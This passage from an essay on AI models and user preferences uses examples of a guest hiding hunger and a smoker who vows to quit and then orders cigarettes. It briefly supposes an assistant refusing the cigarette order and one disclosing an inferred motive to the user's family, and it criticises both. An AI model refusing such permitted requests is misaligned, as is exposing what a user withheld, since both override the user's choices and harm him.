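People can answer narrower questions. The assistant could ask Nadia whether "thanks" should count as approval of the digest, and she could say no without reviewing everything it believes about her. Her answer would still be a preference statement, and she would have motives for giving it. For example, she might tell the assistant to go by what she says rather than what she clicks because that sounds more dignified.

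### Seeing through people

People choose what to reveal. A guest who says "No, I'm fine" has decided to keep his appetite to himself, and a host who works it out anyway has taken that decision from him. If she then says, "You're starving, you're just being polite," she has also revealed it to everyone at the table. A machine could infer what everyone it talks to has held back, store those inferences and pass them on. Speakers would lose control over what they have said, because others would treat the inferences as their statements. Staying silent wouldn't protect them, since a machine with a good enough model of the speaker could draw conclusions from silence too.

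A defender of pragmatic learners can reply that a literal listener misrepresents people too. The manager who records that the agency workers like the rota also makes a claim about their state of mind, and that claim is false. Taking people at their word does not guarantee respect for them when they had to choose their words under pressure.

Both points are sound, but they apply to different things a listener does. The reply supports drawing the inference, while the objection is most serious when the listener announces the inference, stores it or overrides the speaker because of it. Thomas Nagel argued in *Concealment and Exposure* (1998) that people get along partly by not acknowledging many things they all know. The tactful host knows that the guest may be hungry, but she only leaves the pot within reach.

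### The smoker who asks for cigarettes

On Sunday, Marek tells his assistant, "I want to quit smoking." On Tuesday, he asks it to add a packet of cigarettes to his shopping. Both can be sincere. On Moran's account, the first statement could be an avowal by which he makes up his mind, and on Bar-On's, the second could express a craving.

A literal listener has to discard either Sunday's statement or Tuesday's. If it keeps Sunday's, it refuses the order and treats a grown man's request as a mistake. If it keeps Tuesday's, it notes that he likes cigarettes and may start recommending a cheaper brand. Each literal reading misrepresents him, so the reply to the privacy objection holds here.

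An assistant that looks for motives can easily read too much into his request for cigarettes and decide that he said he wanted to quit only because his daughter was in the room. Suppose the assistant starts with an even chance that he was sincere, and that 80% of sincere quitters would ask for cigarettes within days, compared with 95% of people who had said it for show. His request should then lower the probability that he was sincere only from 0.5 to 0.46. An assistant that wrongly believed that only 10% of sincere quitters would ask so soon would lower it to 0.10 and conclude that he never meant to quit.

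Even if the suspicion were right, acting on it would do harm. A note in his family's shared account that he "doesn't really want to quit" would reveal to his daughter what he had chosen not to tell her. The assistant can behave well without deciding whether the suspicion is right. It can order the cigarettes, record his wish to quit in his own words, with the date, and ask once whether he wants to be reminded of it the next time he buys some.

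The case would be harder if he had said on Sunday, "Don't let me buy cigarettes, whatever I say later." People do sometimes bind themselves with instructions like this about their future requests. The assistant shouldn't read such an instruction into "I want to quit", because someone who says that is asking for much less. If he gave the instruction explicitly and then demanded cigarettes on Tuesday, the assistant would have to choose between two of his instructions. A rule he had agreed to on Sunday, such as a day's delay before any cigarette purchase goes through, would serve him better than the assistant's guess about which instruction he really meant.
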